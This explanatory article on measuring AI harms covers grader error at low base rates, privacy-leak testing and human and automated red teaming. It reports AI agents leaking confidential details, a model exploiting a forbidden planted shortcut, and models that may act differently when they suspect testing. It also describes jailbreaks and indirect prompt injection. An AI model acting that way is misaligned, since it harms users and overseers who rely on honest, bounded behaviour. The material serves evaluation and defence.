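OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Since the October model failed 7.4% of the mental-health test, it is tempting to multiply the two:

0.0001 × 0.074 = 0.0000074, or 0.74 per 100,000 messages.

The 7.4% failure rate comes from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were hard. At the June 2025 volume, that rate would mean about 19,000 harmful replies a day. But most real messages with signs of mania may be much easier to answer well, and the failure rate on them could be a tenth as high or less.

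Choosing hard prompts can also exaggerate an improvement. An old and a new model might each fail on 10% of a large pool of prompts, but on different ones. If testers keep only the prompts on which the old model failed, it will score close to zero and the new one close to 100%, even though the two are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its fixed set of jailbreak prompts for GPT-6 Astra. It expected earlier models to do worse because other AI models had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model not used in Astra's training. This checks that Astra had not merely learned to resist one attacker's methods, but it does not remove the bias against the older models.

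Part of the rise from 27.3% to 92.6% could have the same cause. Williams and colleagues report that when OpenAI later compared scores on its hard prompts with production traffic, the scores predicted the direction of large changes in only 7 of 13 cases. These prompt sets are more useful for detecting when a new model has started to fail on something its predecessor handled well.

### How a grader's mistakes can outnumber the harms

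Testers who want to know how often a model gives harmful replies in use have to grade ordinary conversations. Because nearly all of these are harmless, the grader's errors become a serious problem. Two numbers describe those errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies the grader flags, and specificity is the share of safe replies it leaves unflagged.

Suppose a harm has a true rate of 5 per 100,000 replies. The grader catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 99.9%. In 100,000 replies, the expected results are:

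| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Safe | 100 | 99,895 | 99,995 |
| All replies | 104.5 | 99,895.5 | 100,000 |

The grader produces about 104 flags, of which 4 or 5 are correct. A developer who counted every flag as a harm would report 21 times the true rate.

The same grader would look excellent on a hard prompt set. If 74 of 1,000 replies were harmful, it would catch about 67 of them and wrongly flag about one of the 926 safe replies, so nearly 99% of its flags would be correct. Success on a hard set therefore does not guarantee that most of a grader's flags in ordinary traffic will be correct.

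The estimate that 0.01% of messages contain signs of psychosis or mania has the same problem. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would produce that figure even if there were no real cases. OpenAI cautions that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

### Correcting the observed rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they screen a population for a rare disease with an imperfect test. The share of positive results, q, combines real cases and false alarms. If p is the true rate,

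q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, q is 0.00104495, and the formula recovers the true rate:

(0.00104495 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00005, or 5 per 100,000.

This works only because the example gives the exact specificity. The next table shows how the corrected rate changes when testers' values for the grader are slightly wrong.

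| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.90% (correct) | 5.0 |
| 80% | 99.90% | 5.6 |
| 90% | 99.91% | 16.1 |
| 90% | 99.89% | −6.1 |

An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity barely changes the estimated rate, but an error of one hundredth of a percentage point in specificity triples it or makes it negative, which is impossible for a rate. This is because the formula subtracts about 100 expected false alarms from about 104 flags, so a 10% error in the number of false alarms is twice the number of actual harmful cases.

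Measuring a grader's specificity precisely takes a very large number of safe replies with reliable labels. Testers would need about 380,000 to estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, and about 38 million to estimate it to within 0.001 points, or one false alarm per 100,000 replies. Smaller checks can mislead. By the rule of three, a grader with no false alarms on 1,000 safe replies could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

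Even if the grader's specificity were known exactly, the number of flags in a sample of 100,000 replies would typically vary by about ten by chance, which is more than twice the number of real harms in the sample. Reducing the standard error of the corrected rate to 1 per 100,000 would take about 13 million replies.

Testers can avoid some of this by comparing two models with the same grader. If its error rates are the same for both, the false alarms largely cancel when testers subtract one flag rate from the other, though they still add noise. Suppose a new model halves the rate of harm from 10 to 5 per 100,000 turns. With this grader, the flag rate would fall only from about 109 to 104.5. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 8.3 million turns per model, compared with 470,000 for a perfect grader. The error rates may also differ between models, since a new model might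 trigger more false alarms by writing longer replies or mentioning risks more often.

Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, which makes their forecasts and outcomes comparable. However, a forecast can match the later flag rate even if many flags are wrong both times. The researchers describe their rates as the output of fixed procedures that they had validated but might be imperfect.

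### How well graders agree with experts

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had experts review some of their AI grader's verdicts. The majority of experts agreed with the grader in 83.3% of cases. Some of that agreement would have occurred by luck, so they also reported Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = 0.667.

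These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, which is what a roughly even split of verdicts would produce. Such a grader is useful for ranking models on behaviours that common, but it would be far too inaccurate for a rare harm if its error rates were the same there. With sensitivity and specificity both at 83.3%, it would flag about 16,700 of every 100,000 replies to find four of the five harmful ones.

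Graders almost certainly do better than that on ordinary traffic, because most of it is easy to classify. In OpenAI's replay forecast for GPT-5.6, graders marked about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns as harassment. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-alarm rate on those turns was below 0.01%. Specificity therefore depends on the conversations as well as the grader, so testers can't use specificity measured on difficult cases to correct a rate from ordinary ones. A low flag rate also isn't evidence of good sensitivity, since a grader that missed every harmful turn could have a flag rate of zero.

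Conversations about mental health are particularly hard to grade. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues note that existing benchmarks gave no framework for deciding when to trust an automated judge. To help provide one, they assembled 10,000 real therapeutic conversations and paired each with nine AI-written replies. Transluce checked its graders partly against human labels, and the *Nature Medicine* study had clinicians annotate conversations. Experts can also disagree with one another, so a grader and an expert sometimes disagree because the policy is unclear or the case is debatable.

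### Second reviews and human audits

The cheapest remedy is to send flagged replies to a second grader. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about four of the real harms in the example would stay flagged, along with only 0.1 of the 100 false alarms. Sensitivity would fall from 90% to 81%. But two AI models may well misclassify the same sarcastic joke or passage of fiction. If the second grader repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 50 would remain, and only about 7% of the remaining flags would be real harms.

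Human experts can remove most of the remaining false alarms. An expert can read 104 flagged replies in a day or two, and the grader's specificity then hardly matters because the expert counts the real harms directly. If there are more flags, experts can read a random sample. If they read 1,000 and confirmed 43, about 4.3% of flags would be real, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 5.6%. At 104.5 flags per 100,000 replies, that gives between 3.2 and 5.8 confirmed harms per 100,000. This estimate is likely to be far better than the correction formula's, though it leaves out the harms that the grader missed.

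To find the harmful replies that the grader missed, somebody has to read replies it did not flag. In the example, only one unflagged reply in 200,000 is harmful. An expert who read 10,000 unflagged replies at random and found no harm could conclude only that the grader misses fewer than about 30 harmful replies per 100,000, which is six times the true rate of the harm.

Testers can lower the bound on missed harms by sampling where harm is most likely. Suppose that 1% of conversations concern medicines or self-harm, and that all the dangerous advice occurs there. If experts read 10,000 unflagged replies from that 1% and find no harm, the bound falls to 0.3 per 100,000 of all replies. This bound depends on the assumption about where the harm occurs. An expert who reads only conversations about medicines will not find a dangerous dose in a reply about feeding a dog or baking with cannabis, so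 testers still need to sample some of the other conversations at random.

Testers can also measure sensitivity directly by giving the grader replies that experts already know to be harmful. Monperrus and Stenqvist propose such checks using documented cases. If a grader catches 45 of 50 such replies, its sensitivity is probably between 78% and 97%, which is precise enough for most purposes. That range applies to harms resembling the 50 examples, and the grader may do much worse on kinds of dangerous advice nobody thought to include.

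## Testing for privacy leaks

A model can disclose private information in three ways. It can repeat personal data memorised during training. It can pass information from the current conversation, or from the user's connected email account or calendar, to somebody who shouldn't have it. It can also infer a fact that nobody told it, such as an anonymous author's home town, from clues in the author's writing. Testers need a different method for each, because a developer could remove every phone number from the training data and the model could still send a user's medical letter to their employer.

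### Planted strings

Language models learn by predicting text, and in the process memorise some passages word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce people's contact details from its training data. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), later studies found that larger models, longer prompts and duplicated passages can increase memorisation, and that rare or unique passages are also at risk.

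To measure memorisation, testers have to know what the training data contained, so the developer can insert a canary before training. A canary is a unique made-up string, such as "Maria's access code is 483920176". After training, the developer checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the planted code than to the other possible codes.

Carlini and colleagues proposed this method in 2019. As Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe it, an imagined attacker tries every possible code, starting with the one that the model finds most probable. The canary's rank in that order is the number of guesses the attacker needs. The usual score, called exposure, puts the rank on a logarithmic scale:

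exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank)

A nine-digit code has a billion possibilities. If the model has learned nothing about the canary, its rank will typically be near 500 million, for an exposure of about 1. If the canary ranks first, its exposure is about 30, and the attacker needs only one guess.

Because a canary is a random string that occurs nowhere else, a very high rank is hard to explain by luck. Developers can also plant some canaries once and others a hundred times to measure the effect of repetition. But outsiders can't plant canaries in a company's training data, and nobody can add them once training is over. A random string may also be easier or harder to memorise than a real person's details, which often appear on several web pages in different wording.

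### Completing a training passage

In the standard test, testers take a passage from the model's training data, give the model the first 50 tokens and let it write the next 50. If the result matches the original exactly, they count the passage as extracted. They usually use greedy decoding, which means the model picks the most probable token at every step. The same prompt then always produces the same text, so one attempt per passage is enough.

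Hayes and colleagues ran this test on three models from Pythia, a family of open models, using 10,000 passages from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. Pythia's training data includes these emails. The model with 1 billion parameters completed 0.76% of the passages, the one with 2.8 billion completed 1.3%, and the one with 12 billion completed 3.07%.

A greedy test, which always picks the model's most likely next token, can miss text that users may see, because chatbots normally draw tokens at random. In one example, the largest Pythia model copied 36 tokens correctly and then went wrong because the right token was only the second most likely. With random draws, it had a 16.2% chance of completing the whole passage. Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability p that one attempt reproduces a given record, and calculate the chance that n attempts reproduce it at least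 once as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, a thousand attempts give about a 63% chance, and about 3,000 give a 95% chance. An attacker looking for a phone number can use even an unreliable model, because they can check each number by dialling it.

Testers with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate p in one pass, rather than thousands of attempts, by multiplying the probabilities of the record's tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 87%, then p = 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.001, so the model will rarely write the whole record even though every token in it is likely.

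With unlimited attempts, Hayes and colleagues could extract up to 9.04% of the Enron passages from the middle-sized Pythia model, about seven times the 1.3% extracted in the greedy test. With few attempts, the greedy test exaggerated the risk. It took more than 17 random attempts before 1.3% of the passages had at least an even chance of appearing, and more than 169 before that many were almost certain to appear. Limiting how often a user can repeat a query can therefore reduce leaks. The choice of test also changed which of two similar models looked safer. Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B in the greedy test but less over repeated random attempts.

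### Memory or a good guess

A model may complete a passage correctly without having memorised it, because the ending is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested for this using OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from later entries, which it could not have memorised. When the model had to produce ten tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. Predictability could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

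Personal details are usually short, but some are still reliable evidence of memorisation. A model cannot work out the last six digits of a stranger's phone number from patterns in language, so a correct number is strong evidence that the model memorised it. A correct work email address is much weaker evidence, because the model can often construct it from a name and an employer. Testers could distinguish memorisation from guessing by asking about similar people whose details were not in the training data. However, a correctly guessed address is as harmful as a memorised one to the person who receives unwanted mail.

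Cooper and colleagues also found that a model can memorise a passage without being likely to repeat it. They found evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book had at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ per attempt would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues propose calling a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and can be obtained in a realistic number of attempts.

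### Why an average over records misleads

Suppose a developer tests whether a model will reveal the records of 10,000 people. For ten of them, each attempt has a 10% chance of producing the record, and for everyone else the chance is practically zero. The average chance per attempt is one in 10,000. If everyone had that average risk, an attacker who tried 20 times to get a particular person's record would succeed about 0.2% of the time. For each of the ten, the attacker would actually succeed about 88% of the time.

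A developer can avoid this mistake by reporting, along with the average, the highest probabilities and the number of records above a chosen threshold. The threshold should depend on what the record contains. Hayes and colleagues note that a developer might accept easy extraction of a common phrase but not of personal information. They recommend measuring sensitive types of text separately.

The number of documents that contain a string also matters. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses a definition of memorisation that counts these documents, and treats extraction as potentially more of a problem when few documents contain the string. A phone number that appears on one page is more likely to belong to a private individual than one that appears on thousands, which may be a publicised number such as a crisis line's.

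Testers cannot easily predict which records are most exposed. Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers repeated more often in the training data were easier to extract. But *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), which studied models after further training on smaller datasets, found that the frequency of personal data was a poor predictor of leaks. Extraction rates also differed among seven languages. Testing only the most repeated records, or only English ones, could therefore miss the people at greatest risk.

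### Do these tests predict leaks in ordinary use?

Critics of the completion test can reasonably say that it measures what a determined person could obtain, not what will reach the public by accident, since few users paste the first 50 tokens of a stranger's email into a chatbot. But training a model to act as an assistant does not erase what it has memorised. Milad Nasr and colleagues have extracted training data from production chatbots trained this way.

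The most direct evidence comes from Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* They tested three open models and searched the complete training data for matches to 200,000 outputs. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. The ranges cover four combinations of model and training data.

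| What the model received | Outputs with a long copied passage |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence close to the training topics | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The first three rows support the critics, since natural sentences produced far less copied text than the completion test did. The last row, however, shows that the completion test does not give an upper limit on copying. Most of the text copied without a prompt was harmless, such as software licences, code and templates. But when Barmina and colleagues counted only passages that occurred once in the training data, one model copied them in 6.6% of outputs without a prompt, compared with 5.1% in the completion test.

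Neither result shows how often a chatbot leaks personal data. Barmina and colleagues tested base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they caution against applying the results to models that have had it. Michael Aerni and colleagues had earlier tested chat models with ordinary requests, but they compared the outputs with a snapshot of the web because they did not have the models' training data.

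Barmina and colleagues also left out requests that mention a document's topic, title or author without quoting it. These requests may matter most for privacy. Someone who asks for a named person's phone number identifies the record without supplying any training text. The chatbot may also find the number by searching the web, which a memorisation test can't detect. Completion tests are therefore more useful for comparing models and finding exposed records than for forecasting leaks.

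### Secrets in conversations and connected accounts

The model is often supposed to have session data, so tests have to determine who else may receive it. Many tests use Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect a physician to see but not a bank's loan officer. Testers therefore have to specify the recipient and the purpose as well as the information, which a list of forbidden words can't do.

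In the basic design, testers place a secret near information the model needs for a task, then check whether the secret reaches the wrong person. In *CI-Work* (2026), each workplace scenario normally has four items the model should pass on and four it should withhold. A model that sends nothing can't get a perfect score because it fails to pass on the required items, much as a model that refuses everything fails tests for needless refusal. Across 125 scenarios, models leaked more in messages to superiors than to subordinates.

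*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) applied this design to agents, which are models that can operate software such as email and calendars. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent finds a confidential background check among the documents and includes it, although the manager shouldn't see it and the update doesn't require it. All the people and records are fictional. The researchers had an AI model judge each detail from three points of view, from very strict about privacy to relaxed, and treated a detail as off limits only if the model judged it inappropriate to share from all three. They also checked that an agent could complete every task without the off-limits details.

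Twelve combinations of model and agent software each attempted 936 tasks. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. The agent software also affected the rate, as Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw instead. Agents were much better at protecting information that looks sensitive in any setting than information that is private only in a particular one. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details but 84.7% of personal preferences.

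These rates come from a stress test and don't measure how often leaks happen in ordinary office work. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to make leaks more likely, without asking for the secrets. They kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something.

Each agent attempted every task five times, so the results can be used to check the formula for repeated attempts. If Opus 5 in Claude Code had an independent 32.5% chance of leaking on every attempt at every task, it would have leaked at least once in five attempts on about 86% of tasks. It actually did so on 46.0%, so the leaks must have been concentrated in some of the tasks. The formula should therefore be applied to each task's own probability, because using the average overestimates how many different tasks will eventually leak.

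A model can leak a secret without stating it, so a grader that only searches replies for the secret will miss some leaks. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight commercial models were told to keep a number secret. An attacker asked harmless-looking questions and inferred the digits from patterns in the answers. With Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker recovered all of a four-digit number 82% of the time, compared with one time in 10,000 by guessing. With two of the eight models, the attacker did no better than chance on numbers longer than four digits. Giving Opus 4.6 a more detailed confidentiality instruction raised the share of digits recovered from 5.4% to 64.3%.

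Models can also leak private details from long-term memory. CIMemories, a test by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, stores facts about fictional users and then gives the model tasks such as writing to a landlord. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), leading models disclosed up to 69% of the details they should have withheld. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same test to show that further training for helpfulness can make a model worse at judging what to disclose, so that it might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Developers therefore need to repeat privacy tests after such training, even if it was unrelated to privacy.

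Most of these tests have one user and one task, but in a group chat, a reply has to be appropriate for everyone present. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites a study in which assistants working for one user leaked substantially more in group conversations.

### Inferring facts about a person

To test whether a model can infer personal attributes, researchers give it text by someone whose attributes they already know. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adapts earlier work by Robin Staab and colleagues. In its test, the model reads one person's Reddit comments and makes three guesses about a personal attribute, and the researchers compare the guesses with the true answer.

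Such scores need to be compared with chance. If the attribute is one of five age groups, three different random guesses will include the right one 60% of the time. Memorisation can also inflate the score, since the training data may include the comments alongside the author's profile. Using comments written after the training data ends reduces that risk.

Identifying an author is harder than guessing an attribute, and it gets harder as the number of candidates grows. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combines measurements of writing style with a language model's reasoning to infer who wrote news articles, and reports high accuracy. But a method that wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000 will rarely produce a false match among 50 possible authors, while among a million it will produce about 100, and any of those people could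 suffer for something they didn't write. Tests with a short list of suspects are therefore weak evidence of how a method would perform in a search of the whole internet. *AgentDoxx* (2026) studies the more open-ended case, in which agents use web search to identify people from anonymised text.

### Privacy results in system cards

Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers routinely published extraction rates when they introduced new models, and cited the reports on Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. OpenAI's recent system cards put more emphasis on agents. In OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces, GPT-6 Astra sent data where it shouldn't 4.3% of the time, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models were instructed to get the user's approval before certain actions, as they are by default, the rates were 4.5% for Astra and 8.8% for Sol.

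In tests by Guo and colleagues, Astra leaked private information in 36.9% or 45.0% of tasks, depending on the agent software. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, because both sets of tasks were designed to be difficult but in different ways, and Guo and colleagues counted leaks of details as minor as a hotel booking.

OpenAI also tested dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and handle a user's email and other recurring work. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, including 166 that an attacking model had written to make it disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If the attacks were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the success rate of about 18 per 100,000. But attacks within a run share an agent and mailbox, so they may not be independent. Counting runs instead gives an upper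 limit of about 3% on the share of runs with a successful attack.

Another test gave dots a series of tasks with different permissions. OpenAI found no severe breaches, but moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, rose from 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks to 19.7% with ten. A short test could therefore understate the risk for an agent that works for weeks.

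The GPT-5.6 card contains much less about memorisation. OpenAI reports that it filters training data to reduce personal information, but the card's table of contents lists no memorisation or privacy test, and its table of disallowed content has no category for personal data. OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing them. Without the results, outsiders can't judge how well the filtering worked or whose details got past the filter.

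## Red teaming by people and by AI models

In red teaming, people or AI models look for situations that a fixed prompt set misses because nobody thought of them in advance. The name comes from military exercises, in which the red team plays the enemy. Red teamers read each reply and choose their next message to probe where the candidate model seems weak. A skilled red teamer may therefore find a failure in an afternoon that random sampling would take millions of replies to reach.

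### How an exercise works

Organisers first decide which harms to look for, what kind of user to imitate and what counts as a finding. An instruction such as "Get the model to reveal a private person's phone number that you did not supply" gives testers a target and reviewers something to check, whereas "Look for privacy problems" is too vague. But testers who concentrate on phone numbers are unlikely to notice bad medical advice. When testing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI asked its red teamers both to explore the model for new risks and to attack particular safeguards while engineers were still building them.

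The scope of a red-teaming exercise affects the choice of testers and the access they need. A doctor may recognise a dangerous combination of drugs that a security specialist would miss. OpenAI gave testers access to GPT-4o in phases, and by the fourth phase they were holding live voice conversations in the iPhone app, as a customer would. Testing the finished product shows what users could encounter, but a filter outside the model may hide a weakness in the model itself.

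Red teamers usually have much less time before a product's release than attackers have after it. OpenAI gave 16 researchers with PhDs 40 hours to attack ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that could operate a web browser, before releasing it.

Testers record the whole conversation, the model version and the number of attempts so that others can repeat the attack. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) rates findings by severity, by how reliably independent attempts reproduce them and by how far they differ from known attacks. Experts also audit a sample for false alarms. Reproducing a rare failure can take many attempts. If a prompt triggers a harmful reply once in 200 attempts, a reviewer who tries it three times has a 98.5% chance of missing it. Reviewers then decide which findings matter most. Outside testers submitted 110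 attacks on ChatGPT agent, and 16 of them exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds.

To repair a failure, engineers may retrain the model, change its standing instructions or add a filter. They then repeat the attack, try variants of it and check that the model still answers similar harmless questions. *ARES* (2026) describes a system that automates both attack and repair. Its vulnerability discovery rate fell from 63.5% on the original model to 4.3% on the repaired one. The remaining failures were often ambiguous cases, and training a model to avoid them would typically make it refuse too much. The drop is good evidence that the model became resistant to ARES, but a different attacker might find more vulnerabilities.

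Finally, the developer adds the attack to a regression test, which checks whether an old failure has come back. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra this way against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. A model can pass by learning to refuse a familiar wording, so Kaur recommends reporting the gap between success rates for known and new kinds of attack.

### Staff, specialists, competitions and governments

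A developer's own staff can start earliest and keep testing as the model changes. They know which safeguards the engineers were least sure of. But they also share many of the engineers' assumptions and work to a launch deadline. Hired specialists bring knowledge that the company lacks, but a medical expert on a short contract may spend much of it learning how chatbots fail.

Open competitions attract many more people, with a wider range of ideas. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that a competition it ran with Gray Swan, a red-teaming company, identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. Many of these may be variants of the same weakness, since contestants have an incentive to reuse a trick that works. Organisers therefore have a lot of sorting to do before they can tell engineers what to fix.

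Competition entries can also become a permanent test. Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests in indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI reports that attackers with up to 15 attempts per scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

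Astra looked stronger against GPT-Red, OpenAI's in-house attacking model, which failed on 99.79% of indirect attacks. If attempts were independent, GPT-Red would succeed at least once in 15 attempts in about 3% of scenarios. This is hard to compare with the other test's 8.5% because the two tests use different scenarios. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, and models probably do best against attackers they were trained against.

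Government teams have no product to sell and may know about threats that companies can't discuss openly. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. In July 2025, OpenAI worked with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to find and fix security flaws in ChatGPT agent. Government teams can examine only a few models closely, and they depend on official arrangements with developers for early access.

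Outsiders also find failures without an organised exercise. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggested red teaming and independent evaluation. It also suggested a clear channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, similar to software companies' bug bounty programmes.

### Search by AI models

Automated red teaming runs as a loop:

1. An attacking model proposes an input.
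2. The candidate model answers it.
3. A grader scores the answer for harm.
4. The attacker uses the score to choose its next input.

The attacker can adapt by reading failed attempts and writing a different message, as a person would, or developers can train it to use successful kinds of attack more often. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the attacker earned 1 point for an attack that worked, earned nothing for a properly formatted attack that failed, and lost 0.2 points for a badly formatted one.

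An attacker rewarded only for success has no reason to try a second method once it has found one that works. A thousand successes may then expose only one weakness, while 20 successes of different kinds would show engineers far more to repair. The researchers measured variety by how similar pairs of successful attacks were. On average, an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best of the trained attackers. But among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to have more varied attacks, so developers don't always have to choose between success and variety.

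*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking how varied attacks are as well as how often they succeed, and lists several ways to reward variety directly. Curiosity-driven red teaming adds a bonus for novelty. Rainbow Teaming uses quality-diversity search, which keeps the best attack in each of many categories instead of only the best overall. If the novelty bonus is too large, the attacker may produce strange messages that don't work, and if it's too small, the attacker goes back to repeating itself.

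The loop also works poorly for the rarest failures, because the attacker has nothing to learn from if the first 10,000 attempts all score zero. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that it is often unclear how to look for failures that emerge only in rare situations. A grader that gives partial credit for near misses can help, provided they lead towards the real failure.

A long search also turns up false alarms, where the grader marks a harmless response as harmful, and an attacker that learns from the grader's scores may get better at triggering them. People therefore need to read at least a sample of the attacks the grader marked as successful before anyone starts repairs.

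### Audits over many turns

Some automated tools hold whole conversations with the model they are testing. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that outsiders would see the results as neutral.

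An audit starts with a seed, a short instruction that describes a situation to explore. An auditor model invents the details, plays the user and simulates any tools the candidate model tries to use. If a line of conversation reveals nothing useful, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different approach. The audit ends at a set limit, such as the 30 auditor turns in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception or cooperation with misuse.

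Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds on each model with two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per model, and had three judges score each transcript. Some seeds give the model sensitive private information, so an audit can cover privacy as well as deception. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the share of seeds that could bring out a given behaviour is largely arbitrary. A developer could double the score for a behaviour by doubling the number of seeds that provoke it.

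Even comparisons between models depend on the audit's settings. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to test whether removing risky training examples made a model behave better. With up to 30 turns, the model trained on filtered data scored 2.91 on a ten-point scale of concern, slightly better than the 2.95 scored by the model trained on everything. With a limit of 10 turns, the filtered model scored slightly worse. These differences are tiny, so it may be safest to conclude that neither audit could distinguish the two models.

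It is also unclear how much the overall scores reflect rare failures. Sheahan and Carroll found that Petri ranked 11 models in almost the same order as a test on ordinary public chats did. They suggest that common faults may partly explain both rankings.

Because the auditor invents the setting, the candidate model may suspect that it is being tested. Anthropic added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and rewrote the seeds to be more realistic. For Claude models, these changes together reduced signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. But they also made some temptations harder to notice, so some models missed opportunities to misbehave, and a lower misbehavior score after such a change doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer.

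Newer tools make tests more like real use. An add-on to Petri runs the candidate model with the system prompt and software it would have after release. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has the auditor continue a real transcript for several turns. The paper also describes Gram, a tool that instructs its auditor to observe the model rather than attack it. Observing should work better for finding accidental harms. The pharmacy customer who received a stranger's phone number wasn't trying to trick the chatbot, and an auditor that pushes for misbehaviour may never ask such an ordinary question.

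### What a successful or failed search means

One reproducible failure proves that the model can fail, but not how often users will encounter the failure. An attacker's success rate, like a score on a hard prompt set, applies only to the messages in the test. The rate in production traffic could be far lower because few people write such messages, or higher if the attacker overlooked a common question that the model answers badly.

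*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that success rates from different red-teaming exercises are hard to compare, because teams count success differently. A team that counts a target as broken if any of 1,000 attempts works can report 90% success with a method that works on only 0.23% of attempts. Another team that makes one attempt per target might report 10% success, even though its method is more than 40 times as likely to work on each attempt.

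Whether red teaming finds harmful behavior depends on the auditor's skill as well as on the model. *ANCHOR* (2026) compared Petri with an auditor specially trained to attack agents running on real software. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, Petri obtained a harm score of 13.0 and the new auditor 82.1. Giving Petri the same tasks and a stronger auditor model hardly raised its score. A developer who had used only Petri could have concluded that the model was fairly safe in these situations.

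Developers can guard against this by trying the search on a model with known flaws. *AuditBench* (2026) does so with models in which researchers have planted hidden behaviours. In one setup, Petri holds about 318 conversations with each model, and an investigating agent can read the 50 that the judge rated most worrying. A clean result on a new model is more reassuring if the agent usually finds the planted behaviours, though these may be easier to find than natural ones.

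Running an older model on the same test can sometimes show that the test is able to detect a behaviour. OpenAI gave models very difficult security exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. Sol's result shows that the test can detect such attacks, but OpenAI cautions that the test involved only two planted services and doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

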